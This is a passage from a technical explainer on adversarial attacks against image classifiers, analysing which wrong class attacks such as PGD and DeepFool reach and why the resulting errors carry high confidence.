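In this model the clean runner-up always wins. In Jung and colleagues' ImageNet experiment it won in about 55% of the successful attacks, so real networks must often depart from the model. This can happen most easily when the leading wrong classes are nearly tied. If B's logit started at 2.9 instead of 2, the first step would widen A's lead only from 0.10 to about 0.15. Even a slight difference between the two logit gradients could reverse that lead before the feedback became strong.

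### The margin loss backs one class at a time

The gradient of the margin loss is $\nabla_x(z_r - z_y)$, where $r$ is the current runner-up, so that class gets all the weight. The cross-entropy shares approach the same distribution as the gap between the largest wrong logit and the others grows. In the table above, the two losses differ greatly at the first step and hardly at all at the fourth.

Croce and Hein introduced another loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin loss by the distance between the highest and third-highest logits:

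$$L_{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The subscripts in brackets rank the logits from the highest down, including the true one. The division makes the loss insensitive to the scale of the logits, which avoids the rounding problem, but it also changes the weights. The derivatives of the three losses on the clean image in the example are:

| Logit | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
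|---|---|---|---|
| True class | −0.066 | −1 | −0.063 |
| A | +0.047 | +1 | +0.250 |
| B | +0.017 | 0 | −0.188 |
| C | +0.002 | 0 | 0 |

A positive number means that raising the logit raises the loss. For B, the gradient is positive under cross-entropy, zero under the margin loss, and negative under DLR, where it is three times as large in magnitude as the true class's negative gradient. A has the largest positive gradient under all three losses, which helps explain why attacks with different losses can reach the same wrong class. B has a real chance of catching up with A only if its logit rises for some other reason.

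In a real network, the leading wrong class can change during an attack. Logit gradients overlap, so a step that raises the logit of the leading wrong class, A, also changes the logit of another wrong class, B. If B's logit rises faster, it eventually overtakes A's, and the margin loss switches all its weight from A to B. Cross-entropy's weights for A and B, however, change smoothly and are equal when the two logits tie.

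Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, observed these switches. They call the current runner-up the "CW target class", after Carlini and Wagner, whose names researchers often attach to the margin loss. They compared two attacks on 64 models that their developers had made robust, typically by training them on adversarial examples. One was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD from Croce and Hein that adjusts its own step size. The other was their own Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG), which replaces the gradient $g^{(k)}$ at step $k$ with

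$$s^{(k)} = g^{(k)} + \beta^{(k)} s^{(k-1)}$$

and moves the image by the sign of $s^{(k)}$. Each direction therefore includes part of the previous one, which the attack may have calculated for a different runner-up. The number $\beta^{(k)}$ controls how large that part is and can be negative. The images moved further between steps under ACG than under Auto-PGD, and the runner-up changed more often. ACG also fooled more images on all but one of the models.

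The follow-up paper, *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024), tested whether longer moves cause more switching. In the original attack, $\beta^{(k)}$ sometimes reached about 500, which made successive directions almost identical. The modified attack reduces $\beta^{(k)}$ in such cases and keeps the step size large for longer. With these changes, both the distance between successive images and the variety of runner-up classes increased.

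Large steps make a switch more likely because the gradient describes the logits accurately only near the current image. By the end of a long step, the second most probable wrong class may have become the first. Auto-PGD and ACG both start with steps of twice the perturbation budget, enough to move a pixel across its whole permitted range. PGD with small steps probably switches less often, but neither paper reports switch counts for it. The papers also don't report how many attacks end outside the clean runner-up class, and switch counts can't show this because an attack can change its runner-up several times and return to the original.

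The benefit of more switching was small on these models. With the margin loss on ImageNet, the share of images that the models still classified correctly was 0.10 to 0.34 percentage points lower under the modified attack than under ACG. The modified attack also moved differently through the permitted region, so even this gain may not come from the extra switches.

### From the weight of a class to the final class

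Yang and colleagues used the cross-entropy gradient, including the true-class term, to explain the rates they had measured. (Their gradient has an extra factor of $1/\ln 2$ because they use base-2 logarithms, but this does not affect the shares.) They argued that successful adversarial examples tend to end in the most probable wrong class because a more probable wrong class has a larger coefficient. They also based their gradient aligned attacks on these coefficients.

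Each term multiplies a coefficient by a logit gradient, so the conclusion follows only if the logit gradients are comparable in length and direction. Length matters because a step along a longer gradient changes the logit more. If the gradients were still at right angles, B would gain on A once B's gradient was more than 1.65 times as long as A's.

Direction can matter even if all the lengths are equal. Suppose that A's logit gradient is almost parallel to the true class's, with a cosine of 0.9, and that the others remain at right angles. This could happen if the network recognised A and the true class by mostly the same features. The first step in the table would then have these effects:

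| Logit | Change with all gradients at right angles | Change with A nearly parallel to the true class |
|---|---|---|
| True class | −1.000 | −0.365 |
| A | +0.705 | −0.195 |
| B | +0.259 | +0.259 |
| C | +0.035 | +0.035 |

A's logit falls even though A has 70.5% of the weight, because most of the changes that lower the true logit also lower A's. The gap with the true class narrows by 0.17 points for A and 0.62 for B. At that rate, B would catch up with the true class after about six steps and A after about eighteen. B would also soon become the leading wrong class, and the feedback would then favour B.

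Yang and colleagues say the proof for the margin loss is similar, but in this example the margin loss leads to a different class. Its step raises A's logit by 0.1, lowers the true class's logit by 0.1 and leaves B's unchanged. A slowly overtakes the true class, and B never becomes the runner-up. Given a large enough budget, the model would therefore classify the same image as B under a cross-entropy attack and as A under a margin-loss attack.

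The derivation shows that each step is biased towards the wrong classes that are most probable at that step. It does not establish the final class, which also depends on the logit gradients, how they change as the image moves, and how far the budget lets the image move. The argument fits the step-by-step rate that Yang and colleagues measured, but it extends to the ranking on the clean image only if the wrong class that is most probable at the start stays ahead of the others.

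Pang and colleagues state the missing assumption, which is that the class in which the attack finally ends is already far more probable than the other wrong classes. They therefore keep only that class's term in the sum (A's, in the idealised example), which makes the attack equivalent to one on the margin loss. A's term has 94% of the weight after three steps, so the approximation is good late in the attack, but on the clean image it leaves out almost 30% of the weight. It also cannot explain why the attack ends in a particular class, because it assumes that class already dominates.

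### The missing true-class term

Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, claim that untargeted attacks "are actually targeted". They first observed that, under a 20-step PGD attack, a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier classified almost half of the dog images as cats and more than 40% of the cat images as dogs, compared with 11% by chance. They call such similar classes hard-class pairs and say that each class acts as a virtual target for the other.

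Their proof uses the last layer of the network. Before that layer, the network has turned the image into a list of features, $h(x)$. The last layer holds one weight vector $w_j$ for each class and multiplies it by the features to get the logit, $z_j = w_j^\top h(x)$. Hou and colleagues state in their Lemma 1 that, for a model that classifies clean images perfectly, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\, \nabla_x\!\left(w_j^\top h(x)\right)$$

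The paper's appendix derives the full gradient correctly, including the true-class term with its coefficient of $p_y - 1$. It then assumes the model is perfect and sets $p_y$ to 1, which removes that term and the true class's weight vector with it.

This step is wrong. If $p_y$ is 1, every other probability is 0, so the terms that the lemma keeps also disappear. The gradient is then exactly zero, and Croce and Hein found that rounding causes the same problem in practice. If $p_y is only close to 1, the dropped weight, $1-p_y$, is small, but it equals the sum of the remaining weights. Greater confidence does not help, because the dropped and remaining weights shrink together. Perfect accuracy would not justify the assumption either, since a model can rank the true class first on every image without giving it a probability of 1.

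In the four-class example, the lemma drops a weight of 0.066 and keeps 0.047, 0.017 and 0.002. If the logit gradients are equally long and at right angles, the missing term accounts for 64% of the squared length of the whole gradient. The correct form uses differences between weight vectors:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\, \nabla_x\!\left((w_j - w_y)^\top h(x)\right)$$

Pang and colleagues had published this form three years earlier, in a paper that Hou and colleagues cite.

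Part of the original conclusion still holds. The coefficients $p_j$ are the same in both versions, so the most probable wrong classes still get the most weight. If only one wrong class has any probability, the corrected gradient points in exactly the same direction as a targeted attack on that class. Otherwise, the two directions differ. In the four-class example, a targeted attack on A would put 98% of its weight on closing the gap between A and the true class, compared with 70.5% for the untargeted attack.

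The correction matters most for the hard-class pairs. The lemma suggests that similarity only helps a wrong class, because features that resemble those of the class give it a higher probability and so more weight. The corrected form adds an opposite effect. If $w_j$ is close to $w_y$, their difference is short, so each unit of weight does less to close the gap. For two weight vectors of length 1, the difference has a length of 1.41 when they are at right angles and only 0.45 when their cosine is 0.9. The observed confusion of dogs with cats suggests that the first effect is often larger, but the lemma cannot show this because it leaves out the second.

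Hou and colleagues checked one possible objection, that some classes might have much longer weight vectors than others. In three ResNet classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the lengths ranged from about 1.0 to 1.13, and within any one network the longest vector was at most 7% longer than the shortest. If the classes follow CIFAR-10's usual numbering, "cat" has the shortest vector in all three networks, so an unusually long weight vector does not explain why the dog images end up there.

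But these lengths describe only the last layer. An attack changes pixels, and the earlier layers may make the features that distinguish one pair of classes much more sensitive to pixel changes than the features that distinguish another. Two classes with equally long weight vectors can therefore have logit gradients of very different lengths with respect to the pixels. The table of weight lengths also omits the angles between the vectors.

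## Distance to each class boundary and similarity between classes

A wrong class can have a high probability even if the image must move far to reach it. An attack succeeds once the image has moved far enough for some wrong class's logit to exceed the true class's. That distance depends on how large the gap between the two logits is and how quickly it closes as the image moves.

### The nearest boundary

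The boundary between the true class and class $j$ consists of the images for which $z_j = z_y$. To estimate how far away it is, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start with a linear classifier, whose logits change at a constant rate as the image moves in any one direction. Write $g_j = \nabla_x(z_j - z_y)$ for the pairwise gradient of class $j$. The gap closes fastest along $g_j$, by $\|g_j\|_2$ for each unit of distance, so the image reaches the boundary after moving

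$$d_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|g_j\|_2}$$

The nearest class is the one with the smallest $d_j$. This is exact for a linear classifier, because the image cannot cross another boundary before reaching the nearest one. For more distant classes, the formula gives only the point where $z_j$ equals $z_y$, and the image may have entered another wrong class before reaching it. Some pairs of classes may not share a boundary. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) suggests that an ImageNet model might have a boundary between two types of fish but none between planes and alligators.

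Under the max norm, every pixel value can move by the same amount at once. If each moves by $d$ in the direction that favours class $j$, the gap closes by $d$ times the sum of the absolute values in $g_j$. That sum is the $\ell_1$ norm, so the distance becomes

$$d_j^{\infty} = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|g_j\|_1}$$

In the earlier example of an image with 150,528 pixel values, this puts A about 7.3/255 away, just within the budget of 8/255.

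The choice of norm can change which class is nearest. Suppose $g_A$ and $g_B$ both have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1, but $g_A$ has 100 nonzero entries, all equal, and $g_B$ has 10,000, also all equal. Their $\ell_1$ norms are then 10 and 100. If A's gap is 3 and B's is 4, A is nearer in $\ell_2$ distance (3 against 4), but B is nearer under the max norm (0.04 against 0.3).

Real networks are not linear, so DeepFool repeats the estimate as the image moves:

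1. Compute the logits and the pairwise gradients at the current image.
2. Choose the wrong class with the smallest estimated distance.
3. Move the image to the point where the linear approximation places that boundary.
4. Stop if the model's answer has changed. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also lengthen the final perturbation by 2% so that the image ends up past the boundary rather than on it. The chosen class can change from one round to the next, and the method finds very small perturbations but doesn't guarantee the smallest possible one. On GoogLeNet, the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation averaged 0.19% of the image's, compared with 4.7% for FGSM at the smallest perturbation size that fooled the network on 90% of images. (FGSM suits the max norm, so an $\ell_2$ comparison puts it at a disadvantage.) A linear approximation is unlikely to be far off over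 such a short distance.

### A runner-up that is not nearest

In the four-class example, the true class has a logit of 6, A has 3 and B has 2. Suppose the pairwise gradients of A and B are at right angles, with lengths of 1 and 3 respectively. The boundary with A is then 3/1 = 3 away, and the boundary with B is 4/3 ≈ 1.33 away. B's boundary is less than half as far away as A's, although A is the runner-up and is 2.7 times as probable as B.

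An attack on the margin loss with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2 fails. It moves the image straight towards A, which narrows A's gap from 3 to 1 and leaves B's at 4. A remains the leading wrong class throughout, so the attack never moves the image towards B.

The cross-entropy gradient weights each pairwise gradient by the probability of its class, so B's longer gradient partly offsets its lower weight. The table shows an attack that takes steps of length 0.5 and recomputes the gradient at each step. The table omits C, which has less than 4% of the weight at the start.

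| Steps taken | A's gap | B's gap | A's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 73% |
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.89 | 56% |
| 2 | 2.47 | 1.50 | 28% |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.02 | 8% |
| 4 | 2.39 | −1.48 | 2% |

B overtakes A at the second step and overtakes the true class at the fourth. At that point the image is a distance of 1.93 from where it started, which is still within the budget.

In general, B is nearer than A when

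$$\frac{\|g_B\|}{\|g_A\|} > \frac{z_y - z_B}{z_y - z_A}$$

Here the right-hand side is 4/3, so B's pairwise gradient must be more than a third longer than A's. If the true logit were 16 instead of 6, the right-hand side would be 14/13, and B's gradient would only need to be about 8% longer. Other things being equal, the clean ranking should therefore predict the nearest class less reliably when the model is very confident in the true class.

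Attacks on real models also miss wrong classes that they could reach. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, attacked a network they had trained on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10. With 20 steps and a budget of 8/255, PGD succeeded on 48.3% of images with the cross-entropy loss and on 49.1% with the margin loss. When they attacked each wrong class separately, at least one attempt succeeded on 51.4%. Their explanation, which the four-class example illustrates, is that a wrong class other than the leading one may be easier to reach. Some of the improvement may also come from making nine attempts instead of one. Cross-entropy did slightly worse than the margin loss here, so its advantage in the four-class example is not typical.

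### Why probable classes are usually near

A wrong class that is similar to the correct one tends to have both a high probability and a nearby boundary. If the last layer's "dog" and "cat" vectors point in similar directions, image features that fit the "dog" vector well will also fit the "cat" vector fairly well.

But similarity also shortens the difference between the two weight vectors, which makes the gap close more slowly. To see which effect is larger, suppose that every weight vector has length 1, that the features have length $s$ and point exactly along the true class's vector, and that the cosine between the vectors of the true class and class $j$ is $c$. Then

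$$z_y - z_j = s(1-c), \qquad \|w_j - w_y\| = \sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

and the distance to the boundary, measured in features, is

$$d_j = s\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

For $s$ = 10, this gives:

| Cosine with the true class | Logit gap | Length of the weight difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.41 | 7.07 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 2.24 |

As the cosine rises from 0 to 0.9, the gap shrinks to a tenth but the length shrinks only to about a third, so the distance falls. In this idealised case, ranking the classes by probability gives the same order as ranking them by nearness.

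Trained networks only approximate these conditions, and Yousefzadeh points out that the closest class in feature space is not always the one with the second-highest probability. His figures for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 suggest that, in that model, exceptions occur only when the two classes have similar probabilities. The lengths of the weight differences ranged from 0.876 to 0.969 across all pairs of classes, so B can be nearer than A only if its logit gap is at most 11% larger. The average distance to the boundaries was 5, which corresponds to a logit gap of about 4.4 to 4.8. At that distance, B can be nearer only if its logit is within about 0.5 of A's, which means that B has at least 60% of A's probability.

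These distances are between feature vectors. The earlier layers can be more sensitive to some pixel changes than to others, so B can still be nearer in pixels when A is nearer in features, and lengths as unequal as 1 and 3 are still possible.

Models often confuse dogs with cats on CIFAR-10, which fits this explanation. Hou and colleagues plotted the features of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together in two dimensions. The dog and cat images formed neighbouring groups, which suggests that their features are similar. However, the gaps between groups in a t-SNE plot are not to scale, so the plot cannot show how far a dog image is from the boundary with "cat".

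### Retraining on easily confused classes

If similarity causes these errors, a network that separates similar classes better should make fewer of them. In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial examples made against it during training. Hou and colleagues developed a version called self-paced adversarial training (SPAT), which places special emphasis on similar classes.

SPAT fixes the length of every weight vector at 1 and the length of the features at $s$. Each logit is then $s\cos\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class $j$. Before computing the loss, SPAT multiplies the logits by

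$$m_y = 1 - \cos\theta_y + \beta, \qquad m_j = \cos\theta_j + \beta \quad (j \neq y)$$

The factor for a wrong class is large when the image resembles that class, and the factor for the true class is large when the image fits it badly. Hou and colleagues normally used $s$ = 5 and $\beta$ = 0.2. Suppose that a dog image has cosines of 0.9 with "dog", 0.8 with "cat" and 0.1 with "ship", and that there are no other classes:

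| Class | Factor | Ordinary probability | Probability in the SPAT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.3 | 61.5% | 6.5% |
| Cat | 1.0 | 37.3% | 91.6% |
| Ship | 0.3 | 1.1% | 1.9% |

The network classifies the image correctly, but the loss rises from 0.49 to 2.74, almost entirely because of "cat". Training will therefore keep pushing dog features away from the "cat" vector long after the network classifies dog images correctly.

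Another part of the loss compares the probabilities on the clean image, $p_j$, with those on the attacked image, $p'_j$. Besides the usual measure of the difference between two distributions, it includes

$$\sum_j \left(p_j \log\frac{p_j}{p'_j}\right)^2$$

which mainly penalises changes to classes that were probable on the clean image.

After this training, 30.6% of the attacked dogs became cats, down from almost half in a network with no adversarial training. This drop isn't clear support for the explanation, because the published figures don't show whether the errors became less concentrated or just less frequent. The network without adversarial training gets almost every attacked image wrong, so cats made up nearly half of its errors on dogs. The retrained network classified 58.3% of all attacked images correctly and got 41.7% wrong. If dogs were typical, cats would account for 73% of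 its errors on dogs, a larger share than before. The share would have stayed at one half only if the network got 61% of the dogs wrong, which is possible because dogs may be harder than average.

The robustness results raise a further doubt. Hou and colleagues compared SPAT with six other forms of adversarial training, including the standard one from Mądry and colleagues. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 still classified correctly under five of the seven attacks they tested, all with a perturbation budget of 8/255. FAB searches for the nearest class boundary, and Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks, including FAB.

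| Attack | Standard adversarial training | Best of the six alternatives | SPAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.2% | 61.5% | 61.7% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.7% | 55.9% | 58.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner (margin loss) | 48.6% | 51.2% | 50.6% |
| FAB | 47.7% | 48.6% | 48.5% |
| AutoAttack | 46.9% | 47.9% | 48.1% |

SPAT's lead over standard adversarial training is 11.6 points under PGD but only 0.9 under FAB and 1.2 under AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, its 0.2-point lead over the best alternative is smaller than the usual variation between runs, which Hou and colleagues put at under 0.5 points. (They claim the best result on six of the seven attacks, but their table shows five.) SPAT therefore moved few more boundaries outside the budget than standard adversarial training did. Most of its gain seems to come from making the cross-entropy gradient less useful to an attacker. The 30.6% figure comes from a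 PGD attack, the kind against which SPAT looks best.

With a larger network, a WideResNet-34-10, the lead under AutoAttack was a more convincing 1.5 points over the best alternative.

SPAT also changes several things at once. In separate tests against PGD, the full method reached 59.6% accuracy. Removing the factors from the accuracy part of the loss, where they most directly target similar classes, lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. Removing the extra penalty on changed probabilities lowered it by 3.4 points, and no longer fixing the vectors' lengths lowered it by 6.0. These tests measured overall accuracy, not the share of errors on dogs that went to cats. A fairer test of whether similarity is the cause would give the extra weight to random pairs of classes in one network and to similar pairs in another, then compare that share.

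### How often the leading classes are within reach

The agreement between nearness and the clean ranking needs to be measured directly, by finding the nearest point on the boundary with each wrong class for every image and checking where the nearest class ranked. *The Missing Margin* (2023) uses a suitable search, which looks for the closest boundary point for each wrong class separately, accepts a point when the outputs for the two classes differ by at most 0.001, and keeps the class with the smallest Euclidean distance.

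Gao and colleagues measured this less directly, by comparing attacks on every wrong class with attacks on only the three or five that ranked highest on the clean image. The table gives the success of the narrower attacks as a share of the success of attacking every wrong class. SVHN is a set of photographs of house-number digits.

| Dataset | Wrong classes | Top three only | Top five only |
|---|---|---|---|
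| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 99.13% | 99.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 99.49% | 99.82% |
| SVHN | 9 | 98.78% | 99.67% |

The CIFAR-100 result is the most informative, because three classes are only 3% of the alternatives. If attacks could often reach only a class outside those three, leaving out the other 96 would have lost far more than half a percent of the successes. Gao and colleagues also tried ranking the classes on adversarial examples instead of the clean image, but this helped very little.

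The percentages probably look somewhat better than they should, since the success rates appear to include images the model misclassified before any attack. The loss is small either way. On CIFAR-10, the full search succeeds on roughly half of the test images, so 0.87% of the successes is less than half a percentage point of all images.

These results show that if any class is within the budget, one of the three leading classes nearly always is, but they don't establish that the runner-up is nearest. For example, with a budget of 8/255, an attack toward the runner-up succeeds if its boundary is 6/255 away, even if the boundary of the third-ranked wrong class is only 4/255 away. The results also come from adversarially trained networks, which may differ from ordinary ones.

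An experiment by Jung and colleagues provides a hint about ordinary networks. They used 16 attacks, including DeepFool, which aims for the nearest class boundary. On the images where all 16 attacks produced the same wrong label, DeepFool therefore reached the same class as the attacks on the loss. Their results don't show how often that class was the runner-up on those images.

### Curved boundaries and random restarts

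Each distance estimate relies on the gradient at a single point, so a boundary that bends towards the image may be nearer than the formula suggests. Gowal and colleagues tested how much a model's gradients vary by collecting them at a hundred random points around each test image and checking whether they mostly lay along a few directions, as they would in a nearly linear model. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST model was far from linear. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues' attack results fit earlier findings that adversarially trained classifiers behave almost linearly around the training images. The linear formula should therefore work well for the kind of network in which Gao and colleagues found the closest agreement with the clean ranking.

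However, an attack can fail even on a perfectly linear model. The margin loss is the largest of several logit differences. In a linear model, each difference is a linear function of the input, so the loss is convex and can have more than one local maximum within the attack's budget. Gowal and colleagues give an example with three classes and an image that consists of a single number. Increasing the number favours one wrong class, which never overtakes the true class within the budget, while decreasing it favours another, which does. The attack moves in whichever direction increases the loss at its starting point, so it fails from half of all random starting points, and two attempts succeed 75% of the time.

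PGD was then run from two random starts on each of a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When both wrong classes were reachable within the perturbation limit, PGD always succeeded. When only one was, it succeeded 92.4% of the time, and in the remaining cases both runs moved towards the unreachable class.

Something similar seems to happen on real photographs. On the CIFAR-10 models, more random restarts of ordinary PGD soon stopped helping, and hundreds of them were less effective than a single start aimed at each wrong class. Gowal and colleagues conclude that, for some images, very few starting points lead to an error. This suggests that restarts on the same image often move toward the same leading wrong class.

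On the MNIST model, by contrast, 1,800 ordinary restarts lowered accuracy to 88.21%, slightly below the 88.43% achieved by attacking each class in turn with the same amount of computation. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, attacking each class separately did better, lowering accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for ordinary restarts. The differences are small, but they are in the direction expected from curvature, because a new starting point can matter more than a new target where the loss has many local peaks.

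Results from other attacks also suggest that random pixel changes add little variety. Yamamura and colleagues found that their conjugate gradient attack succeeded about as often with one run of 500 steps as with five randomly started runs of 100 steps. They attributed the variety of its search to the directions of its steps rather than to its starting points.

*Output diversification* varies the starting points more deliberately. Yamamura and colleagues describe the attacker as picking a random combination of logits and first moving the image to increase it. In the experiments in *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020), these restarts worked better than ordinary ones, though the first restart was sometimes worse because a random direction can lead to a dead end. This is indirect evidence that ordinary restarts don't explore many different classes, since deliberately spreading out the logits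 should have helped less if they did. But success rates don't show which classes the restarts reached, because two restarts can both succeed and still end in different wrong classes.

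## Why the wrong class gets high confidence

A model predicts a wrong class as soon as that class has the highest logit, but it is confident only if that logit is far above all the others. After a PGD attack, the photograph of jeans was classified as "miniskirt" with 99.34% confidence. The MNIST digits that Wei and colleagues attacked with one large step also ended up in a few classes, yet the model gave the winning digit barely more probability than the other nine. The reason an attack lands in a particular class therefore can't fully explain the model's confidence in it.

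### What happens after the boundary

The cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, and nothing in it marks the point of misclassification, so an attack that runs for a fixed number of steps keeps raising the loss after the image crosses the decision boundary. The probabilities below come from the same idealised four-step attack as before, in which each step lowers the true class's logit by one point.

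| Steps taken | True class | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 74.2% | 20.4% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 34.7% | 57.2% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 86.4% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 96.1% | 2.4% |

If an attacker stopped at the first error, the model would classify the image as A with 57% confidence. Two more steps raise that to 96%. Meanwhile, the gradient's coefficient for the true logit, which is $1-p_y$ in size, grows from 0.07 on the clean image to 0.65 after the second step and 0.99 after the fourth.

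Raising the cross-entropy means minimising the model's confidence in the true class, as Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) point out in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. The loss therefore does not directly reward confidence in one wrong class. If the four-class model gave the true class 1% and the others 33% each, the loss would be 4.6. If it gave the true class 5% and A 90%, the loss would be 3.0, although the model would be much more confident in its error. PGD tends to produce the second kind of result because of the feedback described earlier.

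Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, tracked this process in ResNet-50 on 1,000 adversarial examples, using the basic iterative method and the Carlini-Wagner attack for 100 steps each. The average confidence in the wrong class reached 100% after only a few steps, while its logit kept rising. The model classified three altered versions of an arctic fox photograph as "radio" with 100% confidence, but with very different logits. Both attacks were targeted, so they directly raised the logit of a chosen class. An untargeted attack may take longer to reach the same confidence.

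Normally trained models are so often highly confident when wrong that their confidence is useless as a warning sign. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained models with normally trained counterparts. Under PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the normal models were on average more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. A fixed-budget attack should produce this pattern, because on images the model still classifies correctly, the attack has lowered the true class's probability without pushing another class above it, while on the others it has kept raising a wrong class's probability.

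Grabinski and colleagues also used Square Attack, which changes the image at random until the label flips. The normal models' confidence helped to separate errors on these images from correct answers on clean images, almost as well as the adversarially trained models' confidence did. The researchers conclude that adversarial training overfits the gradient attacks used in it. The stopping rule is probably part of the reason too, since an attack that stops when the label flips doesn't go on to raise the model's confidence in the wrong class.

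### Attacks that stop at the boundary

*DeepFool* and similar attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls these minimum-norm attacks and distinguishes them from maximum-confidence attacks, which maximize confidence in the wrong class within a fixed perturbation budget. At the decision boundary, the wrong class and the true class have equal logits, so neither can have a probability above 50%. If class A started three points behind and the logits changed linearly, overshooting the boundary by 2%, as DeepFool does, would put A only 0.06 points ahead, for a confidence of at most 51.5%.

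The Carlini-Wagner attack can produce either kind of example. In its loss, given earlier, the parameter κ is the lead over every other logit beyond which the target class earns nothing more. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced it to control how strongly the model misclassifies the image. If the attack reaches that lead on a model with $K$ classes, the target's probability is at least

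$$p_t \geq \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\kappa}}$$

with equality when all the other classes are tied.

| κ | Lowest possible confidence, 10 classes | Lowest possible confidence, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 94.3% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 95.7% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

In practice the true class is often the only close competitor, so κ = 0 gives a confidence of about 50% in the wrong class. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that a slight further change to such an image may undo the error. CIFAR-10 measurements in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) agree with the table. Confidence in the wrong class was low at κ = 0 and, with a strong enough attack, reached almost 100% at a κ of about 10.

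Raising κ further hardly changes the confidence, but it still changes the example. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on different halves of the training data, made adversarial examples on one and tested them on the other. The success rate rose linearly from κ = 0 to κ = 20, where it levelled off near 100%, even though the first model's confidence is already at least 99.96% from κ = 10 upward. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, argue for a similar reason that softmax confidence is a poor measure of an adversarial example's strength.

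Other attacks allow similar control over confidence. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) proposes counting an FGSM or PGD attempt as successful only when the wrong logit leads by a chosen amount. Changing the budget can also control confidence. *ML-LOO* (2019), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, uses PGD with a budget of 0.03 for high-confidence examples and 0.005 for low-confidence ones.

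A larger budget doesn't help a single-step attack in the same way. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023), which tested a large family of CIFAR-10 networks under FGSM, the average confidence in the predicted class fell again at larger budgets. FGSM takes only one step, so it can't correct its direction later. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) tested eleven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with their settings adjusted for high confidence where possible. Most reached high confidence, including the basic iterative method, but FGSM and DeepFool often produced low-confidence errors, as did JSMA, a targeted attack that changes only a few pixels.

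These are averages and tendencies, and the starting image also matters. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) gives an example in which the model recognises a photograph of a Samoyed with only 40.1% confidence. After a perturbation of size 0.03, the model classifies it as "Eskimo", presumably ImageNet's Eskimo dog, with 76% confidence. This is lower than in the miniskirt example, but almost twice the model's original confidence in the correct class.

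### Calibration and temperature

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on about 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence. The usual measure, the expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that calibration had worsened as networks became more accurate, and that the networks of the time, such as ResNet and DenseNet, were systematically overconfident. The simplest remedy, and often the best, was temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a number $T$ fitted on held-out images.

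Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three newer vision models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident on ImageNet, so it is no longer safe to assume that a model is overconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly, but its calibration error was 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older vision transformer. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016.

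Two other papers report similarly low confidence. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), the fitted temperatures for a set of brain-scan classifiers all lay between 0.58 and 0.68, and a temperature below 1 means that a model was underconfident. The developers had trained these classifiers with label smoothing, which assigns a small share of the probability in each training label to the wrong classes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes the uncorrected probabilities of CLIP and SigLIP, two models that match images to text, as nearly uniform.

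Good calibration on clean images does not ensure good calibration under attack, because calibration depends on which images the model is given. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling made EVA's calibration worse on severely corrupted photographs. The temperatures for the brain scans, fitted on images that were easy for the models, also made the models too confident on a harder test set. An attacker selects images on which the model is wrong, which is a more extreme change than corruption or a harder test set.

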